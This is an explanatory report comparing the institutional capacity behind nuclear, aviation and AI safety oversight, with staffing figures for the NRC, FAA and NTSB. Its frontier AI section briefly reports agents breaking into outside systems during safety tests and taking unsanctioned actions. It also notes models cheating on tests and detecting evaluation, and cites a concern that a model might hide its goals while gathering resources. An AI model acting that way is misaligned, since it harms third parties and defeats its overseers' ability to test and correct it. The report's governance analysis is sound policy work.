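# Institutional capacity required to deploy advanced AI safely

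## What is institutional capacity, and why does advanced AI raise the question?

Institutional capacity is the combination of people, expertise, money, legal authority, access to information and independence that an organisation needs to do a job reliably. It matters most for organisations that look after a high-hazard technology, meaning one whose failure can kill many people or do irreversible damage. Nuclear power and commercial aviation are the standard cases. An operator, such as an airline or a power company, runs the system and is primarily responsible for its safety. A regulator, a public body with legal power to set rules, inspect and enforce, oversees the operator. Other organisations test equipment, train staff and investigate accidents. Most of these organisations took decades to build, and many were created after a disaster. Governments and AI companies are now arguing about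 whether the most capable AI systems need comparable institutional capacity, and how much.

Debates about regulating AI tend to focus on which rules to write and which agency should be responsible for them. Before these debates began, an article in LSE's *Capacity in regulation* observed that people who discuss regulation dwell on techniques and jurisdictional boundaries and neglect whether the regulator can do the work.

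### The parts of capacity

Suppose a country has a dam inspectorate with 300 engineers, a generous budget and modern instruments, but the law lets inspectors onto a dam only when the owner invites them. If a crack opens in a dam and the owner doesn't invite them, they can't inspect it, despite their staff, expertise and money. Hiring another 300 engineers would not help, because the inspectorate lacks access, which one new clause in the law could provide.

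Staff and expertise are the two parts of institutional capacity that people most often confuse. Headcount is easy to state, usually in full-time equivalents (one FTE is one person working full time for a year), but it gives little idea of what those people can do. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on strain in AI governance, borrows a distinction from the sociology of science between interactional expertise, which is enough to hold a credible conversation with the engineers who build a system, and contributory expertise, which is enough to help build it. The paper claims that AI governance today relies on interactional expertise, which starts to fall short as systems become harder to understand from outside.

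AI testers need money for computing power and test material as well as staff, and some of the material is expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder cybersecurity test would require information about software flaws unknown to the software's makers (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and EquiStamp would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

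Authority is the power to require or forbid something. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews the laws, guidance and strategies of twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union, that host no leading AI developer. Almost every body responsible for evaluating AI in these jurisdictions lacks the power to act on what it finds.

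Access is the ability to see what one is supposed to check, and independence is the freedom to report it without fear of the company or the minister. In AI the two are hard to separate, because outside testers mostly lack the authority to demand access and rely on companies to invite them. Testers often share a single connection to the model, with a cap on usage. Relying on invitations also weakens their independence. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the independent evaluator METR, told Axios that "you have to stay on their good side" because companies grant access voluntarily.

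The last element is time to act, which official lists tend to leave out. Article 8 of the *1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety*, a treaty on civil nuclear plants, requires each country to give its regulator "adequate authority, competence and financial and human resources" and to separate it from anyone who promotes nuclear energy. It does not mention time, probably because reactors take years to build, which gives regulators years to review the design. Some AI testers, by contrast, told Axios that they now get days with a new model, down from weeks.

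Aviation audits offer some evidence that the parts of institutional capacity do not always develop together. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, audits how fully states have implemented its safety oversight requirements. In ICAO's *USOAP Report 2022 2024*, the average score was 68.67 per cent. Scores were lower for accident investigation (56.05), the resolution of known safety issues (57.14) and qualified technical staff (63.21). These are averages across states, so they cannot show which state lacks what, and the gaps are moderate. But they suggest that finding a problem and getting it fixed are separate abilities, and that the second is scarcer.

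A score can also hide the difference between independence and legal authority. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) rates the institutional capacity behind a country's AI policy on a scale and puts both at the same level. An independent body with no legal authority has no obvious place on that scale. According to Schwab and colleagues, powerless evaluators are common.

### The jobs, and why counting bodies misleads

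Capacity is always capacity to do something. Eleven jobs recur across high-hazard technologies, and the nuclear treaty covers nearly all of them.

| Job | What it involves | Article of the *1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety* |
|---|---|---|
| Standard setting | Writing the safety requirements that everyone else works to | 7 |
| Design | Building in several layers of protection, with technology proven by experience or test | 18 |
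| Independent testing | Checking the designer's safety claims by analysis and test | 14 |
| Licensing | Deciding whether the system may run, and on what conditions | 7, 19 |
| Operation | Running it within set limits and by approved procedures | 19 |
| Maintenance | Keeping it in the condition that the safety analysis assumed | 14, 19 |
| Monitoring | Inspecting the system and its operator for as long as it runs | 7, 14 |
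| Incident reporting | Telling the regulator promptly about events that matter for safety | 19 |
| Accident investigation | Finding out what happened, so as to prevent a repeat | None by name; 19 comes closest |
| Training | Supplying enough qualified people, and retraining them | 11 |
| Emergency response | Preparing and rehearsing plans for an accident, on site and off | 16 |

The division into eleven is for convenience, and other divisions are possible. ICAO's oversight manual, *Doc 9734 part A*, divides a state's part of the work into eight "critical elements". One of these, the resolution of safety issues, has no row above. The treaty covers accident investigation under a general duty to learn from operating experience, while ICAO audits it as a separate area.

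The number of organisations is even less fixed. The treaty defines the regulator as "any body or bodies" with the legal authority to license and regulate, so a country could comply with one agency or a dozen. Britain could be said to have one, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, which regulates safety at nuclear sites. But the *Report of the Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-Up Mission* (2024), from an international peer review visit in January 2024, lists fifteen departments and agencies under "regulatory body visited", including health inspectorates and the environment agencies of the UK's four nations. Both counts are correct because the jobs can be grouped in different ways.

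For both nuclear plants and AI, it is therefore much more useful to ask who does each job, and whether that body has the authority, access and skill the job needs, than to count organisations. It also matters which jobs the same organisation does. A company can sensibly design, run and maintain a system and train its own staff. But if it is also the only one testing its safety claims, that job is assigned but not really being done.

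### Frontier AI and where it runs

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that companies build on them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define frontier models as those no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, defines them as models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. A regulator can count operations without testing the model, but Brundage and colleagues prefer to use capability because it bears more directly on risk.

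Few companies build such models, and most of those companies are in the United States and China, as Schwab and colleagues note. Other countries have to govern products made by companies they can neither license nor tax.

These models now work as agents as well as answering questions. Given a goal, an agent plans, writes and runs code, uses other software and carries on through a long task with little human help. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, recalls that four years earlier models could barely write a coherent line of code, and that they now write most of the code at major AI companies. A single inspection is less informative for an agent, because the developer keeps changing both the model and the software around it. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

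Public deployment means that a company lets customers or the general public use a model. Criminals can then use it for cyberattacks, the model can give false medical information, and a fault in the model affects every product that other firms have built on it.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. Companies have a strong motive to do this, since a model that can do AI research helps to build the next model, and the leading company can pull further ahead. Stix and colleagues worry that a model with its own goals might hide them while it gathers resources and works on its successors, or that a company might accumulate great power without anyone outside noticing.

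Some arrangements fall between releasing a model to the public and withholding it entirely. In April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page description of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public because of its skill at cyberattack. Anthropic gave selected partners access so that they could strengthen their defences first, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*.

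An AI system can harm outsiders before its developer releases it. Axios reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's models, acting on their own during a safety test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The same month, the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed nineteen cases, across ten evaluation runs, of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people, according to Schwab and colleagues. These cases arose in testing and fall well short of the takeover of a research programme that Stix and colleagues describe. METR, which examined internal AI use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), expected agents running without permission inside a company to become substantially harder to stop within months.

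A regulator that acts only at public release would have missed all of this. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research and is one of Stix's co-authors, wrote in a post that Axios quoted that external deployment is "no longer the important barrier for harm".

### Two starting points

Some people conclude from this that AI needs institutions on the scale of those for aircraft or nuclear reactors. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, whose company would have to follow the rules, wants a framework modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration. It would include mandatory tests above a computing threshold and government power to block or delay an unsafe model, according to *Why Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wants AI regulated like aviation and pharma* in Business Standard. In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2026) calls for the US to create a new agency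 immediately, preferably with five members and independent of the president, but doubts that the Supreme Court would now let Congress make it independent.

To gauge how large such bodies would be, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023) looked at seven British regulators in areas such as food, medicines, railways and nuclear sites. In 2022 they ranged from about 336 to 2,945 full-time-equivalent staff, and the institute expected AI to need resources of the same order of magnitude. It argued by analogy, on the grounds that AI is becoming infrastructure and infrastructure regulators are this large, rather than estimating the staff needed for each task.

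Özcan finds in *Establishing AI risk thresholds* that governments commonly set the acceptable level of risk in nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines, and developers must show that they meet it, whereas AI companies mainly govern themselves. Hassan Shahidi of the Flight Safety Foundation, quoted in The Straits Times article *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety* (2026), urged governments not to wait for a catastrophe, since aviation had learnt through accidents.

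Critics argue that institutions on this scale would be premature, too slow, or aimed at the wrong risks. These are separate objections, and the people who make them often want different things.

On whether it is too early to regulate AI, *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (L.A. Times, 2026) distinguishes learning about new risks from imposing binding rules. Its writer advises the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear firms inspect one another, and proposes that AI companies start with similar peer review. The writer warns that reviewers who lack the expertise to spot a problem can be "worse than nothing". The argument supports overseeing AI companies, but with qualified reviewers and without starting with penalties.

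Both camps cite the fact that legislatures move more slowly than AI. Amodei sees this as a reason to hurry. The analyst Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues set out, points to the repeated delays and politically fragile enforcement of the European Union's AI Act, and concludes that countries without a leading developer should concentrate on how people use AI.

The complaint about wrong risks comes partly from people who want more regulation. Before the first AI Safety Summit in 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute reported that many in industry, universities and civil society thought its focus on extreme risks was too narrow. British agencies were already using or testing AI in benefit decisions and police facial recognition, where the danger comes from how the model is used rather than from its raw ability. A commission for frontier models might never examine those uses. The institute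 called the extreme risks "hypothetical", which is a less fitting description after the incidents of July 2026, but its point about everyday harms does not depend on that description. It also argued that regulation need not wait because AI is new, since existing regulators already manage uncertain technologies.

One proposed compromise is a regulator like FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) predicted that the industry and the US administration would converge on something like this model.

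The sceptics are most persuasive about expertise. Chan told Axios that models increasingly cheat on tests and recognise when they are being evaluated, and a thousand more inspectors would not by themselves solve that. But a legislature can provide access and authority before anyone knows how to measure danger well, by giving testers a legal right of access and giving someone the power to halt a model. Testers who have access only by invitation will also take longer to learn how to measure danger.

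## How many organisations does it take to run a nuclear power plant safely?

About a dozen organisations help keep an American nuclear power plant safe. Only the company that runs it and the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), can shut it down on their own authority. The others write engineering codes, sell insurance, plan evacuations or send experts to inspect the plant, and some have more influence than their legal powers suggest.

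The United States had 94 commercial reactors at 54 plants in 2024, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, so a typical plant has one or two. Operators can stop the chain reaction within seconds, but the fuel keeps producing heat long afterwards and can melt within hours without cooling water. Most of the safety work at a plant is meant to keep water over the fuel, even when pumps fail, the power goes out or somebody makes a mistake.

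### Inside the plant

A control room needs operators around the clock, so each post takes several people. NRC rules require at least two senior reactor operators and two reactor operators on each shift at a plant with one running reactor. Those four posts take twenty to twenty-four people, because plants usually rotate five or six crews so that one can train while the others work or rest. Other operators walk the buildings, turning valves and reading instruments. The NRC licenses control-room operators individually, and its *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027* sets aside 40 full-time-equivalent staff for examining them.

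Maintenance staff test and repair equipment such as emergency diesel generators, which the plant may not need for years. Every eighteen to twenty-four months the plant shuts down to refuel, and hundreds of contractors arrive to do work that is impossible while the reactor runs.

Engineers look after the design. If a mechanic wants to replace a valve with a newer model, an engineer has to check that the new valve will close fast enough, survive an earthquake and leave the plant's safety calculations valid. The average American reactor was about 42 years old in 2024, so many of the people who did the original calculations have retired.

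Quality assurance staff check everyone else's work. NRC rules entitle them to enough authority and independence from cost and schedule pressures to report problems freely. For example, a quality inspector shouldn't answer to the manager who is trying to finish a refuelling on time. Committees of senior staff also review proposed changes and serious events. The company still employs all of these people, so their independence depends partly on how it treats those who report problems.

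A typical plant has 500 to 800 permanent workers, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. They include a large force of armed guards, who must be able to defeat hypothetical attacks that the NRC defines.

The firm that designed the reactor, called the vendor, usually sells the plant fuel, parts and safety analysis for decades. It has no authority over the plant, but it may know the design better than the operator does, and it hears about faults from every customer with a similar reactor. The NRC plans to assign the equivalent of 13 full-time staff to review vendors' technical reports in fiscal 2027.

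### The regulator's share

The NRC has up to five commissioners, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. It can fine operators and shut plants down.

The NRC's most visible staff are resident inspectors, who work at the plant full time. Most sites have at least two. They can legally go wherever they need to without warning, and the NRC normally moves them after seven years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. Specialists from its four regional offices also visit to inspect areas such as engineering and radiation protection.

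During the US federal government shutdown of autumn 2025, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors stayed at their plants, but its regional specialists had to stop their scheduled visits, according to its *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* for January to March 2026. The commission rescheduled some of the missed inspections, did others remotely, and finished 95.9 per cent of the year's baseline programme. The resident inspectors preserved the regulator's access to the plants but couldn't fully replace the specialists' expertise.

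Headquarters staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission review licence applications, write rules, do research and run a 24-hour operations centre. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of experts that Congress made a statutory body in 1957, gives the commissioners a separate opinion on reactor safety.

For fiscal 2027 the NRC requested 1,276 full-time-equivalent staff to oversee 95 operating reactors, or 13.4 per reactor. Their work divides as follows, with small differences due to rounding.

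| Work on operating reactors | FTE requested | FTE per reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight, mostly inspection | 445 | 4.7 |
| Licensing | 303 | 3.2 |
| Supervisors and support | 283 | 3.0 |
| Research | 88 | 0.9 |
| Everything else, including emergency response, training and rule-writing | 157 | 1.7 |
| Total | 1,276 | 13.4 |

With an average of 1.7 reactors per plant, that comes to about 23 NRC staff for each plant's 500 to 800 workers, or roughly one regulator for every 21 to 34 workers. Most of those regulators work away from the plant. The core programme of inspecting power reactors and assessing their performance takes 280 FTE, or about three per reactor. With so few staff, the NRC can only check samples and relies on the operator's staff to check the rest.

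The ratio is easy to misuse because it depends on which NRC staff one counts. The 1,276 FTE include about 30 for 29 research reactors and similar facilities, but exclude 306 for new reactors and 542 for corporate support such as computing and recruitment. Dividing the agency's whole request of 2,606 FTE by 95 roughly doubles the ratio, to 27.4. Neither figure includes contractors or staff at the other organisations that oversee the plant.

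Scale also matters, because the NRC writes a rule or studies a type of steel once and uses the result for dozens of reactors. A country with a single reactor would need more than thirteen people to regulate it, since it would still need a metallurgist, a fire specialist, an earthquake specialist and so on. For the same reason, multiplying 13.4 by the number of frontier AI models would give a meaningless answer.

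The ratio also leaves out legal powers. Plants can't choose their inspectors, turn them away or withhold payment. The NRC expects to recover about 85 per cent of its fiscal 2027 budget from the companies it regulates, but Congress sets the budget and the law requires the fees, so the arrangement is very different from a company hiring its own auditor. The fees still give the industry a direct financial interest in a smaller regulator.

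### The outer ring

The remaining organisations mostly have no power to give the plant orders.

| Organisation | Job | Power over an American plant |
|---|---|---|
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) | Reviews and rates plants; accredits training | None in law; strong pressure through chief executives and insurers |
| World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) | Arranges reviews between operators worldwide and circulates lessons from incidents | None in law; members agree to take part |
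| Code-writing societies | Set engineering standards for vessels, pipes, wiring and so on | None until the NRC puts a code into its rules |
| Insurers | Cover damage to the plant and to the public | Can raise premiums or refuse cover that the plant must have |
| Federal, state and county emergency agencies | Plan and rehearse evacuation and sheltering | Indirect, because a plant needs workable emergency plans |
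| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Publishes safety standards and sends review teams on request | None over safety |

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers is the best-known code-writing society. Its committees, largely volunteers from manufacturers, power companies, inspection firms and government, write the code for pressure vessels and piping. The NRC then incorporates the code into its regulations, sometimes with extra conditions, which makes it legally binding on operators. This gives the NRC access to far more engineering knowledge than it could employ, and it requested only 26 full-time-equivalent staff for all rule-writing on operating reactors. The drawback is that many of the people who write the code work for companies that have to follow it, so the NRC needs enough expertise of its own to know when to add a condition.

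Insurance gives operators a financial reason to care how safely other plants are run. Under the Price-Anderson Act, a US federal law on nuclear liability, each operator buys insurance for harm its plant causes to the public. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, every operator in the country has to contribute, and its share can exceed $100 million per reactor.

Emergency planning can give local government considerable influence. In the 1980s Suffolk County, on Long Island in New York, decided that residents near the new Shoreham plant could not evacuate in time, and refused to take part in emergency planning. The dispute delayed the finished plant for years, and it closed without operating commercially. Today the Federal Emergency Management Agency assesses off-site plans and advises the NRC, which makes the final decision.

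In response to the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, plant operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989, partly because Soviet and Western plants had had few ways of learning from each other. WANO sends teams of experienced staff from one company to examine another's plant and keeps their reports confidential.

The IAEA, an intergovernmental agency in Vienna with about 2,500 staff, has less authority over safety than its reputation suggests. Its inspectors have binding rights in many countries, but those rights are for detecting the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. It needs an invitation to review safety, as it did for the peer review of British regulators in January 2024. It is also the secretariat for the nuclear safety treaty, under which governments review each other's reports. The NRC has requested 4 full-time-equivalent staff for treaty obligations and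 related international work on operating reactors.

### From one agency to many

Nobody designed this structure as a whole. In 1954 Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission the job of both promoting and regulating civilian nuclear power. Critics argued that an agency couldn't judge a reactor impartially while trying to get more of them built. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the commission and transferred licensing and regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Promotion went to a separate agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

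The separation gave the NRC formal independence, but it inherited most of its staff and habits from the Atomic Energy Commission. It was only four years old when the accident at Three Mile Island happened, the worst in the history of American commercial nuclear power.

On 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure, as it should have, but then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators thought it meant the valve had closed. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. Emergency pumps came on, but one instrument showed a high water level, and the operators, who had been trained to avoid overfilling the system, cut the flow. About half of the reactor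 core melted, although the containment building kept most of the radioactive material inside.

In September 1977, a similar valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse in Ohio, another Babcock & Wilcox plant. Operators there had also reduced the emergency flow, but they recovered in time. An engineer at the vendor, Babcock & Wilcox, then wrote memos urging clearer instructions for other plants, but no new instructions reached Three Mile Island before the accident. The NRC had also looked into the Ohio incident. The vendor and regulator between them had the information that the operators at Three Mile Island needed, but neither had a reliable way of getting it to them.

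President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and president of Dartmouth College, to investigate the accident at Three Mile Island. The Kemeny Commission reported in October 1979 that the equipment was good enough that the accident would have been minor if people had not failed. The failures it described went well beyond the operators' errors. The operators were poorly trained, their procedures were confusing, and over a hundred alarms went off in the control room within minutes. The company had also not learned from earlier incidents.

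The commission was equally critical of the NRC. In its view, the regulator had concentrated on licensing new plants and on dramatic failures, such as the sudden break of a large pipe, and had paid too little attention to small faults that people could make worse. It also had no systematic way of learning from plants in operation. The commission blamed a widespread belief that nuclear plants were already safe enough. The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic, concluding that better organisation could not rule out such accidents.

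Kemeny's commission wanted a single administrator to replace the NRC's five commissioners. That didn't happen, but the NRC did tighten its requirements for operator training and emergency planning, put a technical adviser on each shift and expand the resident inspector programme. Kemeny's commission also told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, and the industry had already begun to organise.

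### How INPO got its influence

American power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident. They had seen that one company's failure could turn the public and the government against all of them. INPO now has a staff of several hundred, some on loan from its members, and every American nuclear operator belongs to it.

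About every two years, an INPO team that includes experienced people from other companies spends around two weeks at a plant. They watch crews at work, go through records and interview staff. They measure the plant against the industry's best practice, a higher standard than the legal minimum the NRC enforces. They then tell the chief executive what needs to improve and rate the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

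INPO has several ways to make it hard for a chief executive to ignore its report. It presents the ratings at a yearly meeting of chief executives, so the head of a struggling plant has the embarrassment of sitting among peers who know about its problems and could suffer if it has an accident. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the power companies, covers damage to plants. It requires INPO membership for cover and considers the ratings when setting premiums. INPO can also raise its concerns with those above the chief executive.

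The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had criticised Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, for years without getting much response. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The owner, Philadelphia Electric, proposed a recovery plan, and INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the company in January 1988 that its senior management was part of the problem. The company's two top executives soon left.

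The political scientist Joseph Rees tells this story in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a history of INPO. He argues that the institute worked because an accident at one plant would hurt every operator, and because the NRC backed it with the power to close plants. Peach Bottom supports both points. INPO influenced the company's leaders, which the NRC had struggled to do, but its years of criticism achieved little until the NRC had shut the plant and the owner was losing money every day. This matters for proposals to create an INPO for AI, because peer review is easier to copy than a regulator with the power to stop operations.

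INPO's own contribution to safety is hard to measure. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. But over the same period the NRC was changing its rules, simulators were improving, and operators were discovering that a well-run plant makes more money. The institute's confidentiality, which probably encourages plant staff to be frank, also leaves the public unable to tell whether a rating was too generous.

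### Losing people

The NRC has been shrinking. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works on 13 May 2026 that it had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59 (*Hearing to Examine the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Proposed Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). GAO's *Nuclear Power* (September 2026) finds a net loss of about 500 between July 2024 and June 2026. Most of those who left retired voluntarily. Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), an opinion article that defends the smaller agency, quotes the full GAO report as saying that headcount fell from 2,957 to 2,477 and that the NRC dismissed only four people.

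A federal hiring freeze and a government-wide scheme that encouraged staff to resign both contributed. The NRC's *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* gives 55 hires and 68 departures for April to June 2026, a much narrower gap than before. Freedom Bunker says that hires had overtaken departures again by that spring, but that isn't right for the quarter as a whole.

The NRC's fiscal 2027 request of 2,606 FTE is 196 fewer than Congress approved in the 2026 budget. But the agency projected in June that it would use only about 2,453 FTE in fiscal 2026, so it would have to grow to reach the 2027 figure.

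Experience is harder to replace than headcount. Many of those who left had been at the agency for over a decade, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, an advocacy group, and the vacated posts included the general counsel and the executive director for operations, the most senior staff job. Crowell told the hearing that "interns and fellows" would replace the most experienced people, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*. In its budget document, the NRC says it recruits well at entry level and trains people at length, but struggles to keep them once their skills are worth more to private companies. It lists resident inspectors among its critical needs.

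Congress had tried to help through the ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law to speed up nuclear licensing, which let the NRC hire directly, pay more flexibly and award bonuses. GAO found that in the two years to July 2026 the NRC used only the bonus power, paying a total of $335,000 to 18 people. Officials said they first needed to finish a reorganisation and work out which staff they lacked. The planning tool for identifying those gaps was late, and was due by the end of 2026. GAO recommended finishing it and measuring whether the new powers help. An earlier GAO letter, *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), reported that the NRC had implemented none of GAO's priority recommendations since May 2025, including one to evaluate its recruitment and retention incentives.

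### The case for a leaner regulator

The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told the same Senate committee that he wanted to "do less with less", because some of the agency's work contributed little to safety. On 15 June 2026 the agency reorganised around new reactors, operating reactors, and nuclear materials and waste. It has also cut back inspections. The engineering inspection now takes 175 hours every three years, and a smaller team checks how well each plant finds and fixes its own problems. These and other oversight changes account for 40 of the FTE that the budget would save.

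Decent evidence supports Nieh's position. In the NRC's assessment for 2025, 90 of 95 reactors were in the top performance category, according to RTO Insider's *NRC Finds Minor Violations, Elevates Oversight of 5 Reactors* (2026). Licensing has become faster even as staff have left. The agency renewed the licence of the H.B. Robinson plant in South Carolina in under twelve months, its fastest renewal ever, and approved construction of the first BWRX-300, a small reactor, in fourteen months.

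Freedom Bunker also notes that the last time the NRC expected a wave of applications, in 2007, it expanded to about 4,000 employees by 2010. It still took nearly four years to license two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, and most of the other projects were never completed. Hiring more staff ahead of a boom may not make a regulator's procedures any faster.

Speed and a good safety record don't show whether lighter inspection is safe, however. Inspection findings help determine the performance categories, and the plants earned their 2025 results under the older, heavier programme. If inspectors miss a decline under the lighter one, the ratings could stay high for a while. The commission seems aware of this risk, since it told staff to justify any reduction with data and make sure inspectors still catch problems early.

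Matthew Marzano, a commissioner who used to operate reactors, told the senators that schedule pressure makes errors more likely in complicated work. He was describing the regulator, though safety specialists normally say this about plants.

Some of the bodies that check the NRC are also getting smaller. The budget would cut funding for the NRC's inspector general, who investigates the agency from within, by 24 per cent. In November 2026 the NRC published a rule that limits the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards mainly to "novel or noteworthy" safety issues and ends its regular reviews of the agency's research, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The committee's chairman supported the rule, which takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections first.

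The old argument about promotion has also come back. Since January 2025 the NRC's official mission has included "enabling" the use of nuclear energy. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse told the hearing that the 1974 separation was under threat. He objected that a three-member steering committee, with one member on loan from outside the agency, was overseeing a rewrite of the NRC's rules with no commissioner present. Nieh replied that the committee only managed the project and that commissioners made their own decisions. In October 2026 the NRC began letting applicants reuse safety data from Energy and Defense Department reactor projects. FedScoop reports that critics feared this would bypass independent review, and that the NRC promised to continue evaluating each application itself. To keep that promise, it needs staff who can find flaws in another department's analysis.

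Despite the staff losses, most of the officials and outside experts GAO interviewed were not worried about the NRC's ability to ensure safety, according to the passages Freedom Bunker quotes. GAO said it was "too soon to assess" whether streamlining had made up for the departures. Crowell attributed the recent successes to the agency having reviewed applications more or less one at a time. The fiscal 2027 budget provides for seven construction-permit reviews of advanced reactors, with a total of 49 full-time-equivalent staff.

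## How do aviation, submarines and spaceflight software divide the work of safety?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can station inspectors at American nuclear plants because there are only 54 plants. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) oversees 7,066 certified air operators, 1,312 approved manufacturers and about 943,000 pilots, excluding drone pilots, so it relies much more on licences, records and checks by people outside the agency. Close checking was easier for the US Navy's submarine safety programme and the group that wrote the Space Shuttle's flight software, because each was responsible for a small number of very expensive vehicles with a single owner who could afford it.

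### From drawing board to departure gate

An airliner needs several approvals before it can carry passengers. The manufacturer first applies for a type certificate, which approves the design. Engineers compare drawings, calculations and flight tests with the FAA's airworthiness rules, usually over several years. To get a production certificate, the manufacturer then has to show that its factory can consistently build aircraft that match the design. Each finished aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate. The approvals are separate because a good design can be badly built. The panel that blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 in January 2024 had an approved design, but the aircraft had left the factory without the four bolts meant to hold the panel in place.

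The airline needs a certificate too, and to get it must satisfy the FAA about its managers, manuals, training and maintenance. Its mechanics and outside repair shops also need approvals. An airline pilot normally needs 1,500 hours of flying, a qualification for the particular type of aircraft, and regular medical examinations and simulator tests. If a fault turns up later, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect or repair every aircraft of that type.

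The FAA's aviation safety organisation had 7,477 employees in January 2026, about three times as many as the whole NRC, according to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Oversight and Certification Workforce Plan*. AVweb's *FAA Calls For More Safety Inspectors, Engineers* reports that they include 4,086 inspectors and 728 engineers. The table shows where they work; its inspector figures exclude supervisors.

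| Work | FAA staff |
|---|---|
| Approving designs and dealing with faults in service | 728 engineers |
| Manufacturing of large airliners | 57 inspectors |
| Other manufacturing | 194 inspectors |
| Airlines, including their maintenance | 980 inspectors |
| General aviation, such as private flying | 1,616 inspectors |

Fifty-seven inspectors can't look at every part of every airliner, so they mostly check whether the manufacturer's own inspection system works. The FAA also authorises 8,452 outside people, called designees, to act for it, more than its entire safety staff. Some are doctors who examine pilots, some give flying tests, and others approve parts of a design while working for the manufacturer. This last practice, called delegated certification, was heavily criticised after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

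The FAA can't expand its safety workforce quickly because it recruits people who already know the industry. New safety employees are 46 on average. In fiscal 2025 the agency hired 338 inspectors and lost 424, and it now offers $25,000 to some recruits who accept a hard-to-fill location and stay three years.

### An investigator without powers

The FAA also runs air traffic control, so an accident may be partly its own fault. On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter collided with a passenger jet approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. FAA controllers were handling both, and the FAA had laid out the helicopter route. Its data included more than 15,000 close approaches between helicopters and airliners near the airport over about three years. If the FAA had led the investigation, it would have had to judge its own route, controllers and use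 of data.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and serious accidents in other kinds of transport. Congress created it in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department, and made it independent in 1974. The 1974 law also required the board to evaluate other agencies' safety work.

The NTSB can subpoena evidence, but it can't write rules or punish anyone. This is partly an advantage, because a board that wrote the rules would eventually have to investigate an accident that its own rules had allowed. Congress also bars the use of the board's reports in lawsuits for damages, which helps keep the investigation of causes separate from decisions about who is liable.

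The disadvantage is that the board depends on others to act. It has issued 15,682 safety recommendations, and the Department of Transportation must respond to those it receives but can reject them. AIN's *Task Group* (2026) reported that safety gaps remained at Reagan National 21 months after the collision, including a conflict over altitude requirements on the routes.

The NTSB is small for such a well-known organisation. It had 416 employees in September 2025, down from a high of 445 the year before, and a budget of about $145 million, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). Its chair, Jennifer Homendy, put full staffing at 485 to 500, FLYING magazine reported in 2025. The aviation office had only 118 full-time equivalents in fiscal 2025. Across all kinds of transport, the board takes on more than 1,300 domestic cases a year and helps with about 450 foreign ones.

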